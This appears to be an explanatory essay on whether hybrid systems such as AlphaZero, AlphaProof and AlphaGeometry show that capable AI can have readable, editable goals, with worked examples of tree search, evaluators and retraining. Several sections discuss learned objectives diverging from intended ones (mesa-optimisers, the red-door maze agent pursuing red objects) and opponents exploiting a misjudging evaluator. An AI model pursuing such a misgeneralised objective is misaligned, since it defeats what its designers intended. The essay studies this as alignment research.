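# AlphaZero, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry as evidence on whether capable AI can have explicit goals

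## Explicit goals, learned guidance and the argument from hybrid systems

AlphaZero, AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof are AI systems from Google DeepMind. AlphaZero plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaGeometry proves theorems in plane geometry. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language with a program that checks each proof. An explicit goal here is a success condition that people wrote down and a program can check, such as checkmate or a proof that Lean accepts. All three systems are hybrids that combine an explicit goal with a neural network that learned which moves or steps to try first.

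These systems matter to a debate in AI safety because most other powerful AI has no such written goal. General-purpose language models learn from a vast range of text and reason in ordinary language, and nobody can find a line in one that states its goal. Some researchers worry that such a model could come to pursue something its makers never intended. The hybrids look like a counterexample to the idea that capable AI must have this problem. AlphaZero plays far above human level, and its goal is a rule that anyone can read. The strength of this counterexample depends on where in the system the goal is and what else the network has learned.

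### A goal on one line

Classical planners, which long predate today's neural networks, work from a description of the current state, a list of possible actions with their effects, and a goal test. The goal test is a small function that takes a state and returns yes or no. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one, the test is "every disc is on the third peg". The planner tries sequences of moves until one ends in a state that passes. If the programmer changes "third" to "second" in the test, the same planner produces a different plan. When outcomes differ in how good they are, the programmer instead writes a utility function, which returns a number for each outcome, and the planner looks for the outcome with the highest number.

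A trained network has no counterpart to that word. It consists of numbers called weights, often billions of them, which a training process repeatedly adjusted to improve a score. Programmers wrote the score, but it stays in the training code, and the finished product is only the weights. No known method can reliably identify an aim in the weights, if there is one, or show which of them to edit to change it.

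### Search and guidance in a small game

In one simple game, two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of ten, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A program can play this by tree search. It follows every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game, then works back from the wins and losses. With five counters left, the search finds that taking one is correct, because the opponent then faces four and must leave three or fewer, which the program can clear. The program applies its explicit goal at the ends of the tree, where it checks who took the last counter.

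Chess has too many branches for this, so hybrids use learned parts to reduce the work. A learned proposer, or policy network, suggests which moves to look at first. A learned evaluator, or value network, estimates how promising a position is, so the search can use that estimate instead of continuing to the end of the game. In the counter game, a good evaluator would give a low score to any pile that is a multiple of four, since the player facing one loses against correct play. Both parts learn over many practice games from reward, the number that training is designed to increase, which here could be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

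If we change one line of the program so that whoever takes the last counter loses, the goal changes at once for any search that reaches the end of the game, but the evaluator stays the same. With ten counters left, a search that looks only one move ahead still relies on the old evaluator, so it takes two and leaves eight. That move now loses, because the opponent can take three and leave five, which is a losing pile under the new rule. The right move is to take one and leave nine. Anyone can read and edit the written goal, but the program's play follows the old one until somebody retrains the network or the search gets deep enough to reach the end of the game.

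### What training rewards and what a network pursues

A related gap can arise inside a network that has no search program around it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplied the vocabulary that much of the field still uses for this gap. The paper calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through options, such as plans or outputs, for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. A planner is an optimiser in this sense, but a bottle cap isn't, because it keeps water in the bottle only as a result of a human designer's search for an object that would do so. Many trained networks are probably more like the bottle cap, in that training optimised them but they don't optimise anything themselves.

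Training might also produce a network that runs its own search, in which case there are two objectives to distinguish. The base objective is the criterion training uses to choose among possible networks; in reinforcement learning it is generally the expected reward. Programmers write this objective or train a model to supply it. The mesa-objective (from a Greek word for "below"), or more plainly the "learned objective", is the criterion the resulting network uses to choose among its own outputs. It is whatever criterion happened to produce good scores during training, rather than one that someone wrote.

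Their toy example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward throughout training, so in a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may navigate competently to a red object instead of a door. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "inner alignment" for getting the learned objective to match the base objective. Outer alignment is getting the base objective to match what people wanted, and a written goal can still fail at this if it is the wrong goal.

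This argument was theoretical. The paper states that the machine learning systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous optimisers of this kind, and that without a precise general definition of "optimiser" it would be hard to tell whether a given network was one.

### Who does the searching

For many networks, it is efficient to do the heavy computation once, during training, and end up with a set of well-tuned heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues remark that this approach does not scale in Go, chess and shogi, where the best programs instead used "hard-coded Monte-Carlo tree search with learned heuristics". They had AlphaZero in mind. Monte Carlo tree search is a form of tree search that concentrates on the branches that look promising so far.

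They offer a small model of why search pays in such settings. Training has $P$ bits of "optimisation power" to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidates. The environment contains $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Giving the network the ability to do $x$ bits of search on the spot costs $f(x)$ bits of training, and training spreads the remainder over all $N$ situations. The total that each situation receives is

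$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose $P$ is 1,000 bits, and that learning to search uses 100 of them and adds the equivalent of 20 bits in each kind of situation. With two kinds of situation, a network without search gets 500 bits in each and a network with search gets 470, so plain tuning is better. With a hundred kinds, the network without search gets 10 and the one with search gets 29, so search is much better. The authors admit to many questionable simplifications, but it is clear enough that a network gains more from learning to search as the task becomes more varied.

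If programmers supply the search themselves, the system already has part of that gain. The paper therefore suggests that hard-coded tree search might reduce the benefit of a network's learning its own. No experiment supports this suggestion, and a network could still learn a search under weaker pressure to do so. Researchers have since looked for learned search inside chess networks.

The passage is also awkward as support for explicit goals, because in the arrangement it describes, people hard-code the search and the network supplies the objective, which is close to the reverse of a written goal. Vladimir Mikulik, who co-wrote the paper, still saw an advantage in this arrangement. He thought a hard-coded optimiser gives designers more access to the objective and more control over it, provided the parts learn as intended and no further optimisation develops. Designers can train the component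 that holds the objective directly towards a goal they have chosen, or force it into a particular form. When a network learns its search and its objective together, it is hard to tell which of its weights hold the objective.

The objection is that a learned objective in its own compartment is still learned. It can fit the training cases and be badly wrong in unfamiliar ones, as Mikulik conceded. Being able to locate the objective is useful, but it does not make the objective correct. In the counter game, the outdated evaluator is easy to find but still selects the losing move. AlphaZero combines a fixed rule for winning with a learned sense of position, so praise for its readable goal applies only to the rule.

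### The argument, and who makes it

To get from AlphaZero and its successors to a conclusion about powerful AI in general, three claims have to hold:

1. People can read the system's goal and change it.
2. Such systems are competitive, meaning that they match the best alternative in strength, cost and breadth of tasks.
3. The method extends to open-world tasks, where nobody can list all the possible actions and success conditions in advance.

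The argument depends on all of them. A hybrid with a perfectly legible goal will go unused if a language model outperforms it, and if the hybrid excels only at board games and proving theorems, people will still use the language model for everything else.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, holds the claims about readable goals and open-world tasks, at least as a programme. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) wrote that an advanced machine should have a model of the world learned from sensory input such as video, a lasting memory, and the ability to plan actions "so as to fulfill an objective". It should also be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In a later talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun repeated the list and added that language models get their safety from fine-tuning, a round of further training. The list describes what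 LeCun wants machines to have, and LeCun noted in the same slides that AI is nowhere near a ten-year-old who can clear the dinner table in one shot.

The forum essay *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that LeCun's design could lead to controllable AI, but only if somebody first solves a hard problem with its Intrinsic Cost module, which holds the built-in objective. This objection is serious because, although it is easy to give the objective its own module, nobody yet knows what objective to put there for a machine that clears tables among people.

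Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, is the best-known advocate of hybrid systems. He has spent decades urging neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit symbols, rules and logic. By Marcus's account, LeCun is very sceptical of it. When AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, Marcus (2024), in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, hailed them as proof that the combination works. He argues there from reliability, not alignment, saying that language models cannot check their own work and a symbolic system can. He also pointed out that humans had first translated the problems into formal language.

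Belle and Marcus (2026) don't really do this either, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*. Vaishak Belle, a computer scientist at Edinburgh, and Marcus list the weaknesses of purely neural systems, including poor structured reasoning, opacity and a lack of guarantees, and they argue that AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof show the hybrid approach is viable. They call it necessary but not sufficient, and no "magic bullet". They mention alignment in the closing sentence, where they hope for systems that are "more alignable" but don't argue why these would be. They do cite evidence that networks inside hybrids can learn properties other than the intended ones, which Mikulik also concedes.

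Elsewhere Marcus does argue from alignment. In a 2021 interview for Carnegie Council, *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning*, he objected that systems which learn everything from raw data have no values built in. Marcus (2025), in *LLMs*, held that the makers of language models cannot control them and that the best hope is to build alternatives in "more tractable, transparent frameworks". Marcus (2025), in *The best simple argument for Pausing AI?*, argued that a system that cannot keep to the rules of chess will not keep to laws against harming people, so alignment is hopeless without rule-following. In December 2025 he told an audience that "you can't really align them", according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025).

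This argument is about whether an AI obeys rules, which only partly overlaps with whether people can read and change a hybrid's goal. A program can follow every rule of chess while playing to lose. Commenters on the pausing post raised similar objections. One worried more about an AI that can follow rules but has no motivation to follow moral ones, and another noted that nobody knows how to write rules that capture what people want well enough to be safe. Marcus also relied on the trouble that o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, had with chess rules, which is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

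*A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment* (Wagner and d'Avila Garcez, 2024) makes the most direct case for using neurosymbolic methods in alignment. Its method lets a user query a network in formal logic and then impose a constraint, for instance that people in the same risk category must get the same outcome whatever group they belong to. Anyone can read that formula, but training then distils it back into the network, so the system acts on weights that satisfy the formula to some degree. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez acknowledge that "reasoning shortcuts" can arise, where a network learns concepts that fit the logic but differ from what people meant by them. In AlphaProof, by contrast, Lean checks each finished proof from outside the network.

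Marcus makes a bolder claim about competitiveness, though much depends on what counts as a hybrid. *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* reports a Tufts University experiment that compared a neural network combined with a symbolic planner against vision-language-action models, relatives of language models that control robots. The hybrid succeeded 95% of the time on a three-block Tower of Hanoi, while the best rival succeeded 34% of the time. On a four-block version that it had not met before, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the rivals never finished. It also used nearly two orders of magnitude less energy. But Marcus grants that the hybrid was built for this kind of task, so the result is evidence that hybrids can perform well with little energy, and hardly any evidence that they can handle a broad range of tasks.

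The broader case for hybrids relies on a much looser definition. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus counts Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as neurosymbolic because a large conditional program with 486 branch points surrounds its language model. Hybrids are clearly competitive by that standard, but a system can meet it without having a readable goal. The branches steer the model's work but don't reveal what objective, if any, the model has learned. The competitiveness claim therefore supports the argument only if it is true of systems whose goals people wrote down.

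Marcus gives some of the best reasons for doubt about open-world tasks. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis after months of work with Anthropic's model Claude. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses how much the proof owed to Lean and to mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics. He argues that formal checking is straightforward in mathematics but difficult in biology, business or robotics. A month earlier, when OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results, Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, warned that they might reflect clever use of Lean "in a verifiable domain with no generality whatsoever".

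A second difficulty comes from the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues. A network would gain most from learning its own search on open-world tasks, because they are the most varied. Programmers would also find it hardest to supply a search for these tasks, since a hard-coded search needs a list of actions, a way to predict their effects and a test for success.

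## AlphaZero: a fixed rule for winning and a learned sense of position

The rules of a board game give a hard-coded search everything it needs. In chess, they determine the legal moves, the position that follows each one, and the result when the game ends. AlphaZero's programmers wrote those rules into a simulator that the search can query, and left nearly everything else to a neural network that learned by playing against itself. *Learning to Play* (2026), a reinforcement learning textbook, calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game player can be both general and strong. It was general in that the same algorithm worked for chess, shogi and Go, though DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

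### From a position to a move

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists everything AlphaZero is given before training. Most of it is the rules, which the program uses to work out the position after a move, tell when a game is over, and score a finished game as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. The other items are minor, such as a network input with the same grid shape as the board and a length limit after which chess and shogi games count as draws. AlphaZero gets no piece values, opening book or human games.

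The network takes in a position and its recent history and produces two outputs. The first, from the learned proposer, is a probability $P$ for each move. The second, from the learned evaluator, is an estimate $v$ of how the game will end for the player to move, on the same scale from −1 to +1. In chess, $P$ covers 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program sets the probabilities of illegal ones to zero.

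Before each real move, AlphaZero builds a tree of possible continuations, usually adding one position at a time. DeepMind calls each addition a simulation, although the program doesn't play the game out to the end. A simulation begins at the current position and follows moves that are already in the tree. At each step it takes the move with the highest score on this formula:

$$Q + c \cdot P \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1 + N}$$

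Here $N$ is the number of times the search has tried the move, and $N_{\text{total}}$ is the total for all moves from that position. $Q$ is the average value of the positions the search has reached through the move. So $Q$ favours moves that have turned out well, while the second term favours moves that the network proposed but the search has rarely tried. The constant $c$ sets the balance between them.

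The formula comes from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues), the paper on AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. In a later version, $c$ grows with the number of simulations, so long searches put more weight on exploring. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) gives settings under which $c$ starts at about 1.25 and reaches about 5.2 after a million simulations.

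Suppose $c$ is 1.5 and the search has made 100 visits from the current position, all of them to two moves. Move A has an average of 0.50, a network probability of 0.2 and 80 visits. Move B has an average of 0.40, a probability of 0.6 and 20 visits. Their scores are

$$A: \; 0.50 + 1.5 \times 0.2 \times \frac{10}{81} \approx 0.54 \qquad\qquad B: \; 0.40 + 1.5 \times 0.6 \times \frac{10}{21} \approx 0.83$$

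The search chooses B despite its worse average because the network gave B a high prior probability and the search has rarely tried it. If B's average stayed at 0.40, the search would choose B 56 times in a row before returning to A.

When the path leads to a position that is not yet in the tree, the program expands the tree by adding the position and running the network on it once. It stores the network's probabilities with the new position's moves for use on later visits, and passes the value estimate back up the path. For each move along the way, the program adds one to the visit count and updates the average, reversing the sign of the estimate at each level because one player's gain is the other's loss. If the new position beneath B is worth −0.65 to the player considering B, then B's average falls from 0.40 to 0.35.

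At the end of the search, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. The *Alphazero Primer* from the open-source chess program Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) describes the same choice. Visit counts are a safer guide than averages because a move can have a high average after only two or three lucky visits.

### Learning from its own games

Training begins with random weights, so the first games are nonsense. AlphaZero plays both sides, running 800 simulations for each move. It picks moves in proportion to their visits instead of always taking the most visited one, which gives it a variety of games to learn from. Every position from a game then becomes a training example with two targets. One is the share of visits that the search gave to each move, written $\pi$. The other is the game's final result, $z$. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce this loss:

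$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises the evaluator for predicting the result wrongly. If it gave a position 0.2 and the player then lost, the penalty is $(-1 - 0.2)^2$, or 1.44. The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities, $p$, match each move's share of the search's visits. In the example above, the network gave A 0.2 and B 0.6. If the search had stopped after its 100 visits, training would have pushed the proposer towards 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The last term, which has its own constant $c$, keeps the weights small.

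The search usually finds better moves than the network proposes on its own, so training the network to copy the search improves it. The improved network then guides a stronger search, which produces better training targets. For chess, DeepMind ran this loop for about nine hours and 44 million games, using 5,000 TPUs (Google's specialised chips) to generate the games.

### Where winning enters

The goal of winning enters this process at three points. A rule in the simulator scores each finished game. The evaluator learns from that score, which is its training target $z$. When a line of search reaches the end of a game, AlphaZero uses the simulator's result instead of the network's estimate.

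Everywhere else, the program acts on an estimate of whether it will win. In the opening, a search of 800 positions usually stops far short of checkmate, so nearly all the values it averages come from the network. Even a checkmate is at first only one of many values in the average. If the new position beneath B had been a win by checkmate, B's average would have risen only from 0.40 to 0.43, though it would have kept climbing as later simulations returned to that line.

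The program's estimates can also affect the recorded results. AlphaGo Zero resigned training games that looked clearly lost, so its own evaluation decided the results of those games. As a check, Silver and colleagues had it play a tenth of the games to the end, and they set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations came in games it could have won. The effect is small, but it means the evaluator learned about winning partly from its own estimates.

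The written rule for Go also differed slightly from the one people use. Human scoring is not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries. AlphaGo Zero therefore trained with Tromp-Taylor scoring, which gives an exact answer for any final position. DeepMind used Chinese rules for the matches.

The exact rule inside the search may contribute little to playing strength. MuZero, the successor that Schrittwieser and colleagues describe, searches without a simulator, using a learned world model to predict what follows from an action. The search doesn't treat finished positions differently, and it can continue past the end of a game, where the network should keep predicting the same value. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and was slightly stronger at Go. It still received the true results as rewards during training, but while choosing a move it had only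 a learned prediction of winning. A readable rule in the search is therefore a design choice, and some equally strong programs don't have one.

### Low loss and high scores

AlphaZero's loss measures prediction, and no term in it rewards a win. An evaluator that correctly predicted its every defeat would score perfectly on the term for predicting results. Training promotes winning indirectly, because the search favors moves with higher predicted results and the proposer learns to copy the search.

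Martin and Sandholm (2025), in *AlphaZeroES*, tested whether this detour matters. They kept the network and tree search of an AlphaZero variant unchanged, but trained the weights to raise the score of a whole episode directly. Ordinary training calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, but that calculation can't pass through the branching choices of a tree search. Martin and Sandholm therefore used evolution strategies, a method that runs whole episodes with many slightly altered copies of the weights, then shifts the weights towards the copies that scored well.

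Martin and Sandholm compared the two kinds of training on five one-player tasks. In one, the program had to reach as many targets as possible before time ran out. Another was Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into storage places, and the other three were optimisation problems, such as finding the shortest tour through a set of cities. Direct training on the score did better on all five after the same number of episodes. They suggest that strong play may not require a network's predictions to agree with its search and its results, and that such agreement may be harder to achieve than good play.

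These experiments were small. The networks had hidden layers of 16 units, the search ran eight simulations per move compared with AlphaZero's 800, and none of the tasks was a board game. Evolution strategies might do poorly in chess, where the only feedback from a whole game is a win, draw or loss. But the result still shows that the loss function and the goal are distinct, since the same network and search scored higher when training ignored the loss function.

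Direct training brings the training objective closer to the written goal, but it probably makes the program harder to understand. AlphaZero's $v$ has a clear meaning because training pushes it towards the actual result. When only the score matters, the same output can become any number that makes the search work well.

### The matches against Stockfish, Elmo and AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind first announced AlphaZero's results in December 2017, based on 100-game matches with one minute per move. A year later, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) reported new matches with three hours per player, plus 15 seconds per move. The opponents were Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion; Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion; and a version of AlphaGo Zero.

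| Opponent | 2017 matches | 2018 matches |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish (chess) | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Elmo (shogi) | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | won 91.2% of games |
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 60 wins, 40 losses | won 61% of games |

Chess programmers objected to the conditions of the first match. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, called the results "not particularly meaningful" in a statement that Pineta reposted in *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*. Stockfish has code for recognising critical moments and spending extra time on them, but the match allowed a fixed minute per move, which made that code useless. Romstad also complained that the version was a year old and ran on far more search threads than anyone had properly tested. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) carried a similar objection to the time limit, noting that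 most competitions give each player a total time for the whole game. Chess24 later listed the complaint that Stockfish had too little memory for storing positions.

The 2018 matches addressed most of these objections. Stockfish managed its own time and ran on 44 processor cores, as in the computer chess championship. AlphaZero also won by a large margin against a newer development version and against a Stockfish with a strong opening book. It beat Stockfish even with a tenth of the thinking time. The hardware was still hard to compare, because AlphaZero used four TPUs as well as 44 cores, and Stockfish could not have used TPUs. The Go result also needs qualifying, because AlphaZero played a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for 700,000 steps, while DeepMind's strongest version had trained for 3.1 million.

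AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess while examining about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. Its learned evaluator was good enough to make up for the thousandfold difference in search.

### With the search and without it

The AlphaGo Zero paper gives the clearest measurement of what the search adds. Silver and colleagues entered the network in a tournament without search, where it played the move it gave the highest probability. On the Elo scale they used, a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The network alone reached 3,055, and the full program, with five seconds of search per move, reached 5,185.

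Without search, the network was still a strong player. Its Elo rating was close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the version that used search to beat the European champion in 2015. Researchers have since built chess networks that play very well without a search program. But in Go, search added over 2,000 points, more than the difference between AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Zero.

Search adds much less in other settings. When Schrittwieser and colleagues tested MuZero on Atari video games, scores improved only slightly with more search and levelled off at around 100 simulations per move. The program did well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the proposer. The researchers suspected that looking ahead was less useful in Atari than in Go because the learned model was less accurate. They also suggested that the proposer had already gained much of the benefit of search during training.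 If so, most of the skill is in the weights, and the search program, which people can read, accounts for little of the play.

### What the strongest programs use in 2026

AlphaZero never entered the public championships, and the best chess program today is a changed version of its old opponent, Stockfish. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Stockfish beat Reckless 59 to 41 in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship that ended in April 2026, winning its twelfth title in a row. Lc0, the closest public relative of AlphaZero, was runner-up in the previous six seasons and lost the 2025 final 57.5 to 42.5.

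Stockfish may have overtaken the AlphaZero of 2018 before adopting a neural network. AlphaZero's result in the thousand-game match corresponds to a lead of about 50 Elo points, and Stockfish's developers later reported that version 11 was 150 points stronger than the version that lost to AlphaZero. The comparison is rough, because gains against a program's own older versions tend to shrink against other opponents.

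Stockfish's developers then adopted a learned evaluator anyway, adding a small neural network in August 2020 and dropping the handcrafted evaluation completely in release 16.1. Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search, the traditional method, which assumes the best reply at every turn and skips lines that can't affect the choice. Because the network is small and fast, Stockfish 18 can search over 500 million positions per second on the best hardware. Stockfish 19, also released in 2026, is up to 44 points stronger.

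Alpha-beta search with a neural network now beats the kind of averaging search AlphaZero used in championship play, so the part of AlphaZero that lasted in chess is the learned evaluator. This result goes against one of DeepMind's explanations. Silver and colleagues argued in 2017 that a neural network makes occasional large errors, and that averaging over many positions cancels them, while alpha-beta carries the worst one back to the root.

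In Go, the leading open-source program, KataGo, has stayed closer to AlphaZero's design. It combines Monte Carlo tree search with a network that proposes moves and predicts the winner, and also the score. It is far stronger than any human in ordinary play, although researchers have found strategies that beat it. So the leading programs in both games still pair a written rule for winning with a learned evaluator.

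### Why a new goal needs a new evaluator

If a programmer edited AlphaZero's simulator so that the checkmated player wins, the change would take one line and leave the evaluator out of date, as in the counter game. *Deep Learning & Tree Search*, lecture notes from the university planning course COMP90054, defines the value of a position as the expected final reward when the two players follow particular policies, with no reward until the game ends. The edit changes both the reward and how sensible players would behave, so the old evaluator still predicts the old reward for players following the old policies.

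Reversing the sign of every estimate is not enough, as the counter game with its pile of ten shows. When taking the last counter wins, the player to move loses with 4 or 8 counters left. When taking the last counter loses, the losing piles are 1, 5 and 9. Piles of 2, 3, 6, 7 and 10 are wins under both rules, but a reversed evaluator would call them losses. It would be wrong about half of the pile sizes, the same number as without the reversal. The same problem arises in chess, where an extra queen usually wins the ordinary game but might also help a player force an unwilling opponent to give checkmate.

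Winning by the largest margin in Go fails for a different reason. AlphaGo Zero's training recorded every win as +1, whether the margin was half a point or 30 points. Two positions that are both certain wins therefore get the same value even if their margins differ, so no formula can recover the margin from that value. KataGo can predict the score because its developers trained an output to do so.

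The proposer is out of date as well, and it can keep the search from trying good moves. Suppose the old network gives a probability of 0.001 to a move that would be excellent under the new goal. With $c$ at 1.5 and 800 visits already made, the move's exploration term is only about 0.04. AlphaZero starts untried moves with an average value of 0, so if another move has an average of 0.50, the search will not try this one.

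Some changes of goal need less work. Lc0's evaluator gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and the simplest formula for $Q$ is the chance of a win minus the chance of a loss. For example, a quiet position with a 30% chance of a win and a 70% chance of a draw scores 0.30, while a sharp one with 50% for a win, 15% for a draw and 35% for a loss scores 0.15, so the program chooses the quiet position. If a player in a must-win game counts a draw as a loss, the values become −0.40 and 0, and the program chooses the sharp position without any retraining. This works because the network already predicts the outcomes that the new goal distinguishes. The new values are still approximate, because the probabilities are for games in which both sides play as if a draw were worth something.

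The AlphaZero papers don't report a test in which somebody changed a trained network's goal and measured its play, so the case for retraining depends on what the value estimate means. A long enough search would make retraining unnecessary. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that this kind of tree search converges on the correct value in two-player games as the number of simulations grows without limit. Searching that thoroughly is realistic only when a few moves remain, because chess has about $10^{47}$ possible positions and AlphaZero examined 60,000 per second.

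Retraining at least requires no new data from people, because the program generates its own examples of the new game. The programmer changes the rule and restarts self-play from random weights. Training for chess took about nine hours on DeepMind's hardware.

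## KataGo's blunders: does search correct a wrong evaluator?

AlphaZero's written rule determines who won, but for most of a game the program acts on a network's estimate of who will win. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, and the essayist Gwern Branwen have argued in forum posts about what such a system pursues. Their dispute grew out of Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if, among other things, it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without the reward. As his title suggests, he thinks training on a reward does not produce such agents. In a note added in 2023, he says the essay addresses model-free training, which adjusts a network's behaviour directly and involves no planning.

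Gwern objects that AlphaZero does plan, and that a long enough search would correct any mistakes in the network's estimates, because it would follow every line to the end of the game and use the simulator's result there. On this view the network is only a cache, a store of answers that saves the search some work without changing what the program computes. Gwern's example is that Go programs give up territory when they are ahead to make the win safer, as a system should if it maximises the chance of winning and ignores the margin.

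Turner accepts that a system is optimising for reward if most of its strength comes from searching against the real reward, but he denies that AlphaZero is such a system. He argues that most of its optimisation comes from the learned evaluator, which might track something that only correlated with winning during training, such as capturing pieces. The territory example doesn't settle this, because an evaluator trained on wins and losses would favour safe wins even with very little search.

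The two of them mostly disagree about how far a search of realistic size can correct its evaluator, which is partly an empirical question.

### What the limit theorem promises

The convergence theorem behind Gwern's argument is sound. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) traces it to a 2006 proof by Kocsis and Szepesvári for UCT, the most common form of Monte Carlo tree search. UCT decides how much to explore with a formula much like AlphaZero's, but it has no learned proposer. In 2007, Coquelin and Munos showed that in the worst case the time UCT needs to converge grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree.

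Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions. In the middle of a game a player might have 250 legal moves, so ten million simulations would not be enough to try every three-move sequence. Real searches follow some lines much further, but they depend on the network to select those lines.

A small calculation shows when the errors wash out. Suppose the evaluator gives a position 0.9 when it is really a certain loss, worth −1, and the search visits it 100 times. If the evaluator is right about all the positions further down, the average comes to

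$$\frac{0.9 + 99 \times (-1)}{100} \approx -0.98$$

and the search has corrected the mistake almost completely. If the evaluator makes the same mistake about every position further down, the average stays at 0.9, and it would still be 0.9 after ten million visits. Search can only correct an evaluator by reaching positions that the evaluator judges correctly, or by reaching the end of the game.

### Choosing the move that looks best

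Searching with imperfect estimates has another cost, which comes from the act of choosing. Suppose ten moves are each worth exactly 0.50, and the evaluator's estimates carry independent, bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. No single estimate is biased. But the highest of ten such errors is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the best-looking move appears to be worth

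$$0.50 + 1.54 \times 0.1 \approx 0.65$$

With a hundred moves the figure would be about 0.75. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

It does no harm in this example because all the moves are equally good, but it does when the evaluator is less reliable about some moves than others. Suppose the evaluator correctly estimates one sound move at 0.60, but its estimates of ten bad moves, each worth 0.30, have errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. About half the time, at least one bad move will look better than the sound one, and a program that plays the move with the highest estimate will choose a bad move.

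AlphaZero's search reduces this problem by averaging. The mean of a hundred estimates with independent errors of 0.1 has an error of only 0.01. If the hundred positions all contain the same feature that the evaluator misreads, though, their errors are not independent and averaging does nothing. An opponent can also make the selection worse on purpose. Someone who can steer the game towards many different positions can look for the ones that the evaluator overrates most. (Training against a learned judge runs into the same trouble.)

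### When looking further ahead makes play worse

Around 1980 Dana Nau found game trees in which extra search leads to worse moves, and in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (1982) he demonstrated the effect in a game that people could actually play.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised the game. It starts with a board of squares, each marked 1 or 0 at random. The first player cuts the board in half vertically and throws one half away. The second player cuts what remains in half horizontally and also throws one half away. They take turns like this until one square is left. If that square is a 1, whoever moved last wins. An obvious evaluator counts the 1s still on the board.

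Nau calculated how often a program would choose correctly between a winning move and a losing one with 15 moves to go. A program that looked one move ahead was right 58.8% of the time. Looking ten moves ahead lowered this to 53.8%, and looking 13 moves ahead lowered it to 50.1%, no better than chance. At 14 moves the program was always right, because it had searched almost to the end of the game. The evaluator becomes far more accurate near the end, so the ten- and 13-move searches used better estimates than the one-move search but still made worse decisions.

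At every level the search takes the highest or lowest of several estimates, so it keeps selecting extreme errors, as in the example of the ten moves. Nothing in Pearl's game offsets this, because the strength of one half of a board is no guide to the strength of the other. Nau then changed how the board was filled, so that each move adds or subtracts a point at random and a final square counts as a 1 if the points on the way to it add up to more than zero. Strong positions therefore tend to lead to other strong positions. With the same evaluator and 14 moves to go, accuracy now rose from 88% with a one-move search to 98% with a 12-move search.

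Chess and draughts are probably more like the second game, and Nau suggested that this is one reason deeper search helps in them. The same reasoning should apply to Go, where a single stone usually changes the position only a little. Other researchers blame the mathematical models for the paradox. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) argues that modelling the evaluator's errors appropriately is enough to make the paradox disappear.

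Nau's result concerned minimax search, which includes Stockfish's alpha-beta search. Nguyen and Ramanujan tested whether Monte Carlo tree search, which averages its estimates, has the same weakness. They generated artificial games in which they could set how often a wrong move throws away a won position. When every wrong move did so, more search led to worse decisions whatever else they varied, including how much the tree branched and where the estimates came from. When only half of the wrong moves did so, the effect almost vanished.

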